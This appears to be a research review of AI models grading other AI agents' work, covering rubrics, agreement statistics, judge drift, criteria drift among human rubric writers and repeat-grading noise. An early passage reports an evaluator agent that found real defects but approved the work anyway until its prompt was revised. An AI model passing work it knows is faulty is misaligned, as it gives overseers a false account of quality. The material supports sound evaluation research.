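# Why AI agents grade one another inconsistently, and how their standards are kept aligned

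## How AI agents grade one another and how a grading standard can move

Companies and researchers now routinely use one AI system to grade another's work. The grader, called a judge, is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to write replies to prompts. The work often comes from an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A judge can also be an agent. The judge receives the task, the work and usually a rubric, which is the written criteria and scale it must apply, and returns a score, a ranking or a verdict such as pass or fail.

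AI agents grade one another mainly because human graders are too slow and too expensive to review everything that agents produce. But two judges can give the same answer different grades, and a single judge can grade it differently in a different week or after seeing other material. A team that acts on the grades has to know which of these has happened, because a fix that works for one does not work for another.

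### Where agents judge agents

In software work, the grading agent often decides whether work can move forward. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a system in which one agent plans an application, a second writes it and a third, the evaluator, tests and grades it. Before each stretch of work, the writing agent and the evaluator agree on the criteria for finished work, 27 of them in one case. The evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would. Every criterion has a hard threshold, and if the work falls below any of them, it goes back with written feedback. In early runs, the evaluator would find a real defect, decide it was no big deal and approve the work anyway. The engineer corrected this by repeatedly reading the logs, finding verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting the evaluator's prompt, so the evaluator applied the engineer's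 own standard as far as a prompt could convey it.

Some checkpoints have two stages. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a design for workflows with several agents, a screening component either passes a piece of work or escalates it to a language model for a full review. The model can still accept escalated work, so an overly strict screener wastes some effort, but an overly lenient one lets faults through because the work it passes gets no full review at that checkpoint.

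Automated research systems have gates too: reviewer agents that read and score draft papers. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the author model, so it may well miss the same problems.

In a second arrangement, a group of models grades its own members, without a separate examiner. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The ranking excludes the scores that models gave themselves, leaving 55,440 judgments for each set of grading conditions.

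Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the ones that score well. A judge can score tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a long research report. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that half meets a criterion of weight 3 and fully meets one of weight 1 earns (1.5 + 1)/4, or 0.625. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores each criterion in whole numbers from 0 to 4 and divides by four. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that such criteria are now used in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though their developers have only partly documented the practice.

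Researchers commonly freeze the judge during such training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only the model being trained changes. Freezing the judge removes one way the grading standard can move, but the answers still change as the model learns, and a judge that separated weak answers well may be less able to separate strong ones.

The last setting is a commercial service already in use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes how it samples the records of live agents and scores them continuously, with 13 ready-made evaluators or with a judge model and prompt of the customer's choosing. Typically a dashboard tracks the average score and a team gets an alert when it falls. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that the judge is itself a model that somebody else hosts and updates, so the score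 can fall because the product got worse or only because the judge changed, and the dashboard looks the same in both cases.

### Scores, comparisons and pass marks

A judge can grade pointwise, scoring one answer at a time; pairwise, saying which of two answers is better; or listwise, ranking a whole set. Pointwise grading needs a stable scale, since a 7 today has to mean what a 7 meant last month. Pairwise grading doesn't need one, but its verdict doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both were bad, and each answer can affect how the judge sees the other. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested this with distractors, features that catch a judge's attention without making an answer better. Adding one flipped the preferences of open-source judges far more often in pairwise than in pointwise grading. The pairwise judges also tended not to call a tie, even when the two answers were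 designed to be equal in quality.

A rubric breaks "is this good?" into smaller questions, but how much this helps depends on the wording. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments, and says a task is well specified if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. Different people can also write the same criterion into prompts differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at three papers that used model judges to rate the fluency of summaries from one well-known collection. One paper gave the judge the original definition of fluency with a confusing addition, one wrote its own, and one gave none. The model judges also scored summaries singly or in pairs, on various scales, whereas the original human graders had compared five at a time on a scale from 1 to 5.

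A grading standard also needs a rule for combining the criteria. With a weighted total, a strong mark on one criterion can make up for a weak mark on another, and the work passes if the total reaches a pass mark. With a hard threshold on every criterion, the work fails if it falls short on any of them. Two judges could therefore give the same marks on every criterion and still return opposite verdicts. The Anthropic engineer used both rules. For web page design, the instructions gave more weight to originality and overall design than to technical craft, because the model already did well on craft. For whole applications, each criterion had its own hard threshold.

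How often a judge agrees with human graders also depends on what it can see. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews systems in which one agent judges another by inspecting its whole sequence of actions. In one comparison on 55 programming tasks, such a judge disagreed with the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a model that saw only the finished output. The tasks came with explicit requirements to check off, which presumably helped.

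### Five things that go by the name of inconsistency

Suppose a draft got 7 out of 10 in March and gets 5 in June. At least five explanations are available.

The first is chance. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) summarises earlier repeat-grading studies, which found that judges repeated their own verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Averaging several runs reduces this kind of variation but not the other four.

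But a different, stricter judge may have graded the draft in June. Severity is a judge's consistent tendency to score lower than other judges do, and leniency is the tendency to score higher. Margalit and colleagues call this trait generosity and measure it as the average score a judge gives to everyone else's answers. Since all 12 judges graded nearly the same answers, a low average mostly reflects the judge rather than the answers.

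Context can also affect a grade. The June judge may have read the draft after two better ones, known which model wrote it, or seen what other agents had decided about it. Margalit and colleagues tested for such effects by running their grading three times: with the answers shuffled and the models' names showing, with the names hidden and the order fixed, and with the names hidden and the answers shuffled. In the fixed order, the model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the answers were shuffled and the names still hidden. But each slot in the fixed order always held the same model, so the figure mixes the effect of going first with the effect of anything particular to that model's answers.

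Judge drift is a change over time in the scores a judge gives to the same answers under the same rubric. The usual cause is a new version of the model released under the same name. Li also counts an unannounced edit to the scoring prompt as a cause. Strictly, an edit that changes the criteria creates a new rubric, but the team watching the dashboard cannot tell the difference.

Finally, the human or AI graders may have changed their view of what makes a good draft because of the drafts they read in between. Researchers have observed this change, called criteria drift, in people who grade model outputs. It may well be an improvement, because someone who has read fifty drafts can notice a fault that is missing from the rubric.

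An evaluator cannot tell from one pair of conflicting grades which explanation is right. The evaluator has to change one thing and keep the rest the same, for instance by running the same judge twice on the same day, or by giving the June judge the March draft and nothing else. Even then, a changed grade on an old draft is equally consistent with judge drift and criteria drift. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to find out whether the people who set the standard would now grade that draft differently too.

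### Reliability, validity and what the statistics measure

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or parallel gradings of the same answer agree. Validity is the extent to which a grade reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues, borrowing from measurement theory in the social sciences, link each to a type of error. Random error scatters results when the procedure is repeated, which reduces reliability. Systematic error pushes results the same way every time, which reduces validity, and repeating the procedure does not reveal it. Norman and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first. Its grades would agree perfectly across a hundred runs without reflecting the quality of the answers.

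Agreement between different judges has the same limitation. Margalit and colleagues treat it as a sign of reliability only, since models may share training data and therefore mistakes. To test validity, they had the cohort grade answers to questions with known solutions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the scores the 12 models received from their peers correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for the scores they gave themselves. This is decent evidence that peers can rank models on questions of fact. However, it compares 12 averages, so it does not show how often individual grades were right, and it does not carry over to open-ended questions.

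Where no answer key exists, the usual check is against human grades, and here a good deal turns on the statistic.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Neither changes if one grader always scores a full point lower, even though that point could decide whether a student passes. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, therefore also reports the average distance between the judge's grades and the human grades, and separately checks whether the judge and humans agree on who passes.

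Cohen's kappa deals with verdicts in categories, such as pass and fail, from two graders. It asks how much of their agreement goes beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each pass 90 drafts out of 100. If their verdicts were independent, they would still agree on about 82 drafts (81 that both pass and one that both fail). If they actually agree on 88, kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

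Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. On MT-Bench, a collection of paired answers with expert human preferences, Norman and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement probably does not explain the whole gap. It would have to be about 0.69 to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the study's description of the preferences as balanced. The raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie, and if kappa includes them, ties explain some of the gap.

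Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders and to numerical scales. The formula is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the answers at random. On a numerical scale, large disagreements count more than small ones. If one grader is harsher than another by a constant amount, alpha falls, but the correlation between their scores stays the same. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.867 for four judges on 250 answers, above the conventional threshold of 0.80. Two of the judges came from OpenAI and two from Google, so some of the agreement may reflect habits shared by models from the same company.

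These numbers should all be compared with how well human graders agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the human graders reached an average kappa of 0.801, and it makes little sense to demand more of a model. Chehbouni and colleagues also doubt the human benchmark itself, because if people received vague instructions and each interpreted them differently, a judge that matches their average is matching a standard that nobody defined.

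### A model of how a standard moves

A statistic can reveal that two sets of grades differ without showing how the standard behind them changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer a simple model for that, developed for the case where a new version of a judge replaces an old one. They write the score of an answer x as

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

The list z(x) holds the judge's assessment of the answer on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and w·z(x) is the weighted sum. The offset b adds the same amount to every answer's sum. The function g then converts the total to the reporting scale. Because g is an increasing function, a higher total never gets a lower score. A new judge can differ from the old one in b, w or g.

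Three drafts are enough to show the effect of each change. Draft A scores 4 for soundness and 2 for novelty, draft B scores 3 and 4, and draft C scores 2 and 2. The pass mark is 3. The original judge weighs both criteria equally, has no offset and reports the total unchanged. The last two columns of the table compare each changed judge with the original.

| Judge | A | B | C | Passes | Spearman correlation | Kappa on pass/fail |
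|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | A, B | | |
| Offset of −0.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 1.25 | none | 1 | 0 |
| Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2 | A, B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everything scores 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | A, B, C | undefined | 0 |

In the second row, only b has changed. Zhang and Yang call this an origin change. Every total drops by the same amount, and because g is an increasing function, the drafts stay in the same order. But all three now fail, so the correlation is perfect while kappa is zero. Recalibration can repair this kind of change by using a rule to translate one judge's scores into the other's, without anyone grading the drafts again. Here the rule is to add 0.75, or equivalently to lower the pass mark to 2.25. Recalibration also works if all the weights have been multiplied by the same positive factor c. The general rule is to undo the old g,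 subtract the old offset, multiply by c, add the new offset and apply the new g.

In the third row, the weights have shifted towards soundness. The same two drafts pass, so a check on verdicts would not detect the change, but A now scores higher than B. A is one point ahead of B on soundness and two points behind on novelty. If soundness has weight w and novelty has weight 1 − w, A's lead is w − 2(1 − w), or 3w − 2, which is positive when w exceeds two thirds. This is an order change, and recalibration cannot undo it. To see why, add a draft D with 3 on both criteria. The original judge gave A and D the same score, 3, but the new one gives A 3.6 and D 3.0. A rule that uses only the old score must give both drafts the same new score, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones, and the answers vary enough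 across the criteria, some pairs keep their order and others reverse, so no rule that always preserves or always reverses the old order can reproduce the new scores. The remaining options are to grade the old answers again with the new judge or to keep the old judge, though neither establishes which weights were right.

The fourth row shows a loss of resolution. In the model, g has become almost flat over the range where the answers lie. If it squeezes totals of 2, 3 and 3.5 into 2.9, 3 and 3.05, and the judge reports whole numbers, every draft scores 3. All three pass, and raw agreement with the original verdicts is still two out of three, but the scores no longer distinguish the drafts. Recalibration can't help, because it can't recover different totals from identical scores. Zhang and Yang advise withholding such a judge, or finding a prompt or a kind of task on which it still discriminates.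 The failure is easy to overlook because the written comments can stay specific to each draft even when the scores are all the same, a pattern they found in one of the judge replacements they tested.

How much each change matters depends on what the grades are used for. An origin change, which shifts every score by the same amount, can affect a gate with a pass mark or a dashboard that sends an alert when the average falls. It doesn't affect a ranking by a single judge, because the shift cancels out, and it should cancel out in a pairwise comparison for the same reason. An order change will reshuffle a ranking but leave a dashboard's average roughly the same. In training, a judge that gives every answer the same score provides the algorithm with no basis for favoring one answer over another.

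The model is deliberately simple. Nobody can observe z or w directly, so scores can show which kind of change took place but not which criterion gained weight. The model assumes that both versions read the answer the same way and differ only in how they judge it, which Zhang and Yang doubt. It also leaves out chance and hard thresholds. A judge that required at least 3 on each criterion would fail draft A for its novelty however sound it was, and no choice of weights and offset reproduces that rule in general.

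Severity and judge drift fit easily as differences in b, w or g between two judges or two dates, and context effects fit as parameters that depend on what else is in the prompt. Criteria drift is harder to fit because Zhang and Yang take the standard as given and ask whether the judge has moved away from it. If the people who set the standard now care more about soundness, the judge in the third row is the up-to-date one, and matching its scores to last season's human grades would restore a standard that nobody still holds.

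## Observing people as they write and apply grading criteria

Decades before language models were used as graders, examination boards had trouble with graders whose standards shifted. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished two forms of this problem in writing tests. Rater drift occurs when a grader gradually departs from the shared criteria within one scoring session. Scale instability occurs when graders apply the criteria differently from one session to another. Both definitions assume that the criteria stay fixed, but the criteria themselves have turned out to change when people write rubrics for AI judges.

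### Drift among human examiners

An examiner who gives lower marks on the third day may have become stricter or may have received worse essays. In the Advanced Placement English Literature exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, these explanations were hard to separate because each essay got only one rating. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP English Literature and Composition Examination*, therefore used benchmark essays. A panel of very experienced examiners chose these essays and agreed on a rating for each, and the ordinary examiners received copies to rate during live scoring. The researchers could then compare examiners who otherwise had no essays in common.

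Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed ratings from the 2002 exam with a Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the students' work and the severity of the raters together. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the points on the scale. Recalibration can't restore the distinctions lost when a rater stops giving top marks, for instance. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted towards the mean while their supervisors passed on feedback about the drift.

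The best figure for the size of the effect comes from Measurement Inc., a company that scores tests. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises the company's own research on how steady scoring stayed from one round of testing to another. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Raters of short English answers became slightly more severe, and essay raters became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined drift was estimated to change students' scores by less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points, which is under a quarter of one per cent of the range.

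Individual raters look less steady. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. It reports that individual raters' severity and consistency changed enough to make one round a poor guide to the next. The two results are compatible, because a large exam has many raters and their changes can partly cancel out. When a single AI judge grades everything, there are no other raters to offset its changes, so the figure from school testing probably shouldn't reassure anyone who relies on such a judge.

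### EvalGen and the discovery of criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine people build automatic graders. The researchers had made EvalGen, a tool for developers who have a prompt and many outputs but no reliable way to tell good outputs from bad ones.

EvalGen first has GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, read the developer's prompt and propose pass/fail criteria in plain language. The developer edits the list and decides whether code or a language model should check each criterion. GPT-4 then writes several versions of each check. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or down, and can add a reason for a bad grade. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that best matches those grades.

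The matching rests on two quantities. Coverage, C, is the share of the outputs the developer called bad that at least one check fails. The false failure rate, F, is the share of the outputs the developer called good that at least one check fails. EvalGen combines them into a single alignment score, the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F:

Alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F))

The researchers first tried this on outputs that two of them had graded in full, and compared it with SPADE, a fully automatic predecessor. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks reached a coverage of 0.73 with a false failure rate of 0.39, for an alignment of about 0.66. SPADE reached 0.54 with nine checks. On 84 medical transcripts the two tools tied, and both caught only a third of the bad outputs. EvalGen was at a disadvantage because it used only 16 grades per task while SPADE used all of them. But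 the researchers supplied both the grades and EvalGen's criteria, and a real user might choose criteria that fit the grades less well.

The formula also takes the developer's grades as the truth. The user study made that assumption look doubtful.

Shankar and colleagues recruited the nine participants through a Twitter post, taking the first with experience building products on language models. They included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Each got a ready-made task with 100 tweets and a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities from a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks while thinking aloud, and then had a short interview. Six had EvalGen propose criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two chose to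 grade some outputs before seeing any criteria.

The participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked them out by grading. One of the two who graded first said this had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who hadn't graded first thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples before starting. Even those who graded first kept refining their criteria afterwards, and several participants went back to change earlier grades.

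The researchers report that the same five participants changed their criteria in two ways. When an output was bad in a way they had not anticipated, they wanted to add a criterion for it. EvalGen made this tedious, since adding a criterion meant finishing the whole process and starting again. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants required extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

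One participant, trying to be careful, twice marked an output as bad without believing it was bad, in order to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those grades would look reliable on an agreement statistic, but they no longer recorded what the participant thought, and a judge tuned to match them would learn a standard the participant had dropped.

Shankar and colleagues go further and conclude from cases like the proper nouns that some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person has seen, so nobody can fully settle them in advance. They doubt that the criteria would have settled if the participants had been given another hour or two beyond their 40 minutes, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and new behaviour would presumably prompt new adaptation. They compare this to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive.

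The first finding is well supported, since the researchers saw it happen repeatedly. The second is more of an argument than an observation, because only three participants went back through the tool to revise their criteria, so the researchers had little chance to see whether the revisions would stop. The participants were also working on somebody else's task, with criteria that GPT-4 had mostly written, and people who have run their own product for a year may start with firmer views.

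### Several people, one judge

EvalGen has one user at a time, but a company's grading standard usually has several owners. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied how such groups write criteria for a single judge. They first interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams, five of them from the same teaching chatbot project. They then built a shared tool and watched one team use it.

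The tool, MultEval, lets each person test a change to a criterion privately, see which verdicts it alters and submit it as a proposal with examples attached. Colleagues vote and comment, and an administrator accepts or rejects the change. The tool also labels the disagreement behind a proposal, using five categories from a theory of consensus building. People may disagree because they read the wording differently, expect the criterion to work differently, have different information, want different outcomes or have different tastes.

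The team had four experts in university teaching, all with doctorates and at least seven years' experience. They worked with 26 answers from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to questions an instructor might ask about teaching. Each expert spent ten minutes writing criteria alone, and the group then had 30 minutes to produce a joint set in MultEval. They spent the first ten discussing their lists and agreeing on a vocabulary.

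After that they hardly disagreed. They had a small dispute about whether the names of criteria should be descriptive or uniform, but dropped it because they thought it would barely affect the result. They argued more about authority. At first they resisted appointing an administrator because they were all equals, but they soon appointed one. The administrator saw the job as clerical and accepted proposals without reviewing them, though some of the others had expected the administrator to decide what went in.

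The session does not show that experts agree about grading. The four participants shared an employer, a profession and, as one of them put it, an ethos, and Chiang and colleagues regard the case as close to the best possible. The session was also short, and the participants expected that they would have argued more if a criterion had produced bad verdicts or contradicted their teaching philosophy. People may well not notice that they disagree about a written criterion until they see how a judge applies it.

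In both parts of the study, participants reported that meaning was lost when a person's judgement was turned into a rule for a machine to apply. In the interviews, one person recalled that the developers had kept only the requirements they thought a language model could handle, so the criteria no longer captured the experts' experience. Another team had its experts correct bad answers and give each pair of answers to the developers, who then had to guess why the second was better. The four teaching experts struggled with wording and with how specific to be, and one of them suspected that the wording made no difference to the judge anyway. The team ran out of time to test this by varying the wording and comparing verdicts. The evidence for the loss therefore comes from participants' accounts, and the study did not measure how many verdicts it changed.

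In the EvalGen study, the prompt barred hashtags as entities. One participant took this to mean that a tweet tagged #Nike should not yield Nike at all, while another accepted Nike as long as the # symbol was removed. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which looked for the symbol. The code matched the second participant's grades, but it allowed the plain "Nike" that the first wanted excluded. More grading could not have fixed this, because every candidate check had the same flaw.

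### Clarifying a standard and changing it

"Criteria drift" covers two events that call for different responses. A person may discover what they wanted all along because an output raises a case they had never considered. Or they may come to want something else, such as a lower standard that the model can meet. Both look the same in the record, as a change in the criterion's wording.

The difference matters for grades already given. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs contain only proper nouns and another 25 contain mostly proper nouns. The strict rule passes 60 and the relaxed rule passes 85. If the grader meant the relaxed rule from the start, the 25 failures were mistakes that the grader should correct, and any judge tuned to reproduce them learned the mistakes. If the grader has lowered the bar, the 25 failures were right under the old rule. They remain useful for checking whether the judge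 still applies that rule, but the rise from 60 to 85 doesn't mean the outputs improved. In either case, regrading everything under the new rule makes the figures comparable, though it can't show that the new rule is better.

The proper-noun example could be a case of lowering the standard or of clarifying it. Shankar and colleagues describe the participants as fitting the criterion to the model's behaviour, which sounds like lowering the standard. But the prompt was for well-known entities that appear in a source like Wikipedia, with no mention of proper nouns, so the strict criterion may have expressed the real requirement poorly. The hashtag example looks more like clarification, since the prompt was ambiguous and people had to choose an interpretation. They chose opposite ones, so clarifying what each person wants does not necessarily give a team a single standard.

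People may not be able to say reliably which of the two has happened. When Chiang and colleagues tested MultEval's five categories of disagreement, two of the researchers independently labelled 40 proposed changes to criteria, all written by a language model. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 for differences of meaning and 0.41 for differences of goals, well short of the usual threshold of 0.80, and close to zero for the other three categories. The two researchers agreed only after discussing the cases and tightening the definitions. If trained coders can't reliably tell a difference of meaning from a difference of goals, a developer reviewing their own change of mind will probably struggle too.

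A controlled experiment could better test whether seeing outputs changes people's standards or clarifies the ones they already had. Two groups of graders would start from the same written criteria. One would grade a weak batch of outputs and the other a strong batch, and then both would grade an identical third batch. If the weak-batch group graded the third batch more leniently, the outputs people had seen would have affected their standard. This could still be clarification, because each batch might have revealed different faults. Each group would therefore grade the other's first batch and then grade the third one again. If the gap closed, the graders had probably been learning about faults they all cared about, whereas a lasting gap would suggest that the first batch had set their standard.

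Neither EvalGen nor MultEval had such a comparison, and neither can show how common criteria drift is. Even if the nine people had been a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths. They were not a random sample, because they had answered a call for people interested in validating automatic graders. The size of the effect is also unknown, because nobody counted how many grades the participants would have reversed. A single thumbs up or down covered all the criteria, so the grades could not have shown which criterion had changed.

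All of this evidence concerns people. An AI judge that grades each answer separately under a fixed prompt can't learn from earlier answers, so criteria drift can affect it only when a person or, in some newer systems, software rewrites its rubric. The Anthropic engineer who kept revising an evaluator's prompt after reading its logs was doing this by hand. The improved verdicts would look much the same whether the engineer was conveying a settled view more accurately each time or working out that view along the way.

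## Repeated grading of the same answers by the same and different judges

When people write and apply grading criteria, the criteria, the answers and the graders' memories all change together. With AI judges, researchers can keep the answers and rubric fixed, have one judge grade every answer many times, and then have other judges do the same. This would be harder with human examiners, who would recognise the essays after a few readings.

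### Splitting the variation

With the answers fixed, each score can be treated as a sum:

score = overall average + answer + judge + (judge × answer) + repetition

The answer term is how far an answer's average score across all judges is above or below that of the other answers. The judge term is how severe or lenient a judge is overall. The judge × answer term covers a judge's particular view of one answer, and repetition covers whatever changes when the same judge grades the same answer again. If one judge averages 8 and 6 on two answers and another averages 6 and 4, they differ only in severity. If the second judge averages 4 and 6 instead, it is just as severe overall but disagrees about which answer is better.

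Which terms a study can estimate depends on what it repeats. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per judge and answer, because a single run can't separate a judge's particular view of an answer from chance. A study with only one judge can't measure severity, though its statistics may appear to describe the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example with KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how far a set of yes/no items rise and fall together. The verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, produced a KR-20 of 0.5223, while verdicts with no errors produced 0.5231. The coefficient mostly reflected the answers, so the low value doesn't show that the judge was mediocre.

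### One judge, many runs

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each under identical settings. When the judges labeled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source article, their self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench conversations, it fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

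The stability of scores also depends on the criterion. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five commercial models score answers from a company's chatbot ten times each for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Completeness scores were the least stable, perhaps because completeness depends on what the user needed, which the rubric didn't specify. One answer explained why the chatbot could not supply a diagram. Google's Gemini models rated it fully complete because it justified the limitation, while GPT-4 gave it half marks because it suggested no alternative. Here different judges disagreed, but the same gap in the rubric could easily make a single judge's scores vary from one run to the next.

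Setting the temperature to 0 makes some models grade more consistently, but not all. In Lau's tests it nearly eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash and reduced it in two OpenAI models. It made little difference to two Claude models, one of which became less consistent when grading completeness. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is weak because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which for all three models is no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

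Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. This instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median rate for a task was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but over a quarter of the tasks exceeded 20%. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 trials and checked how often their majority matched the majority of the full set. A single run matched 86.6% of the time, and it took three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were too few to reach 95%.

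A reliable majority takes so many votes because the flips are concentrated in certain tasks. If every task had the average flip rate, a majority of three would be right 95% of the time (0.864³ + 3 × 0.864² × 0.136 ≈ 0.95). But if a judge picks one answer on 60% of its runs, it takes about 65 votes for the majority to match that preference 95% of the time, and if the judge splits evenly, more votes won't help. Yagubyan sensibly recommends running every comparison a few times and adding runs only where the verdicts split. If they still split after that, calling a tie seems fairer than adding more votes.

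These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary grading, because Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the flips may be order effects. At temperature 0 the flip rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes these flips to small numerical differences in the provider's computing, but the changing order could also be responsible. Noise made up 44.7% of the variance in the judges' numerical scores, but this percentage is a poor measure of the judges' reliability, because nearly all the answers averaged above 9 out of 10 and so differed little in quality score. A more useful measure is the margin of error of a single score, which was about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale.

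An average over many answers is much steadier than a single grade. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge regrade 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. They are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

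A judge can grade consistently and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat-grading reliability of 16 judges, at 0.992. But when they showed it every pair in both orders, the first position's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from the expected half.

### Close answers and the order of comparison

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 judges without human labels. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The first measure, instability, is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict changes when the order is reversed. The second is the number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

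Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while a single model wrote all six in the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, had an instability of 7.2% on the easy version and 25.0% on the hard one, compared with 14.3% and 43.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Reinforcement learning resembles the hard version because the judge scores several attempts by the same model. A judge that ranks different models reliably may therefore still be a poor source of rewards.

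Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, a problem they call situational preference. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair. Instability fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that needed changing by 11.0%. Writing the rubric first is easy, but most of the inconsistency remained.

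Going by SAGE's own numbers, shifting criteria don't seem to be the main cause. Each mismatched pair needs at least one change, so the second measure can't be lower than 15 times the first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, this minimum is 3.75, and the actual count was 4.08. The judge therefore seldom preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern one might expect if its criteria changed from pair to pair. Most of the inconsistency was between the two orders of the same pair, which looks more like position bias or chance. The count could miss some circular preferences, though, because a mismatched pair can be settled in whichever direction best fits the ranking.

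Inconsistency also sets a minimum number of errors: if four verdicts have to change before a set is consistent, at least four were wrong. Across the 13 judges, instability had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with error rates on questions with known preferences. A SAGE run can cost less than $7, so it is a good way to screen out bad judges. But passing doesn't show that a judge is good, because one that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score.

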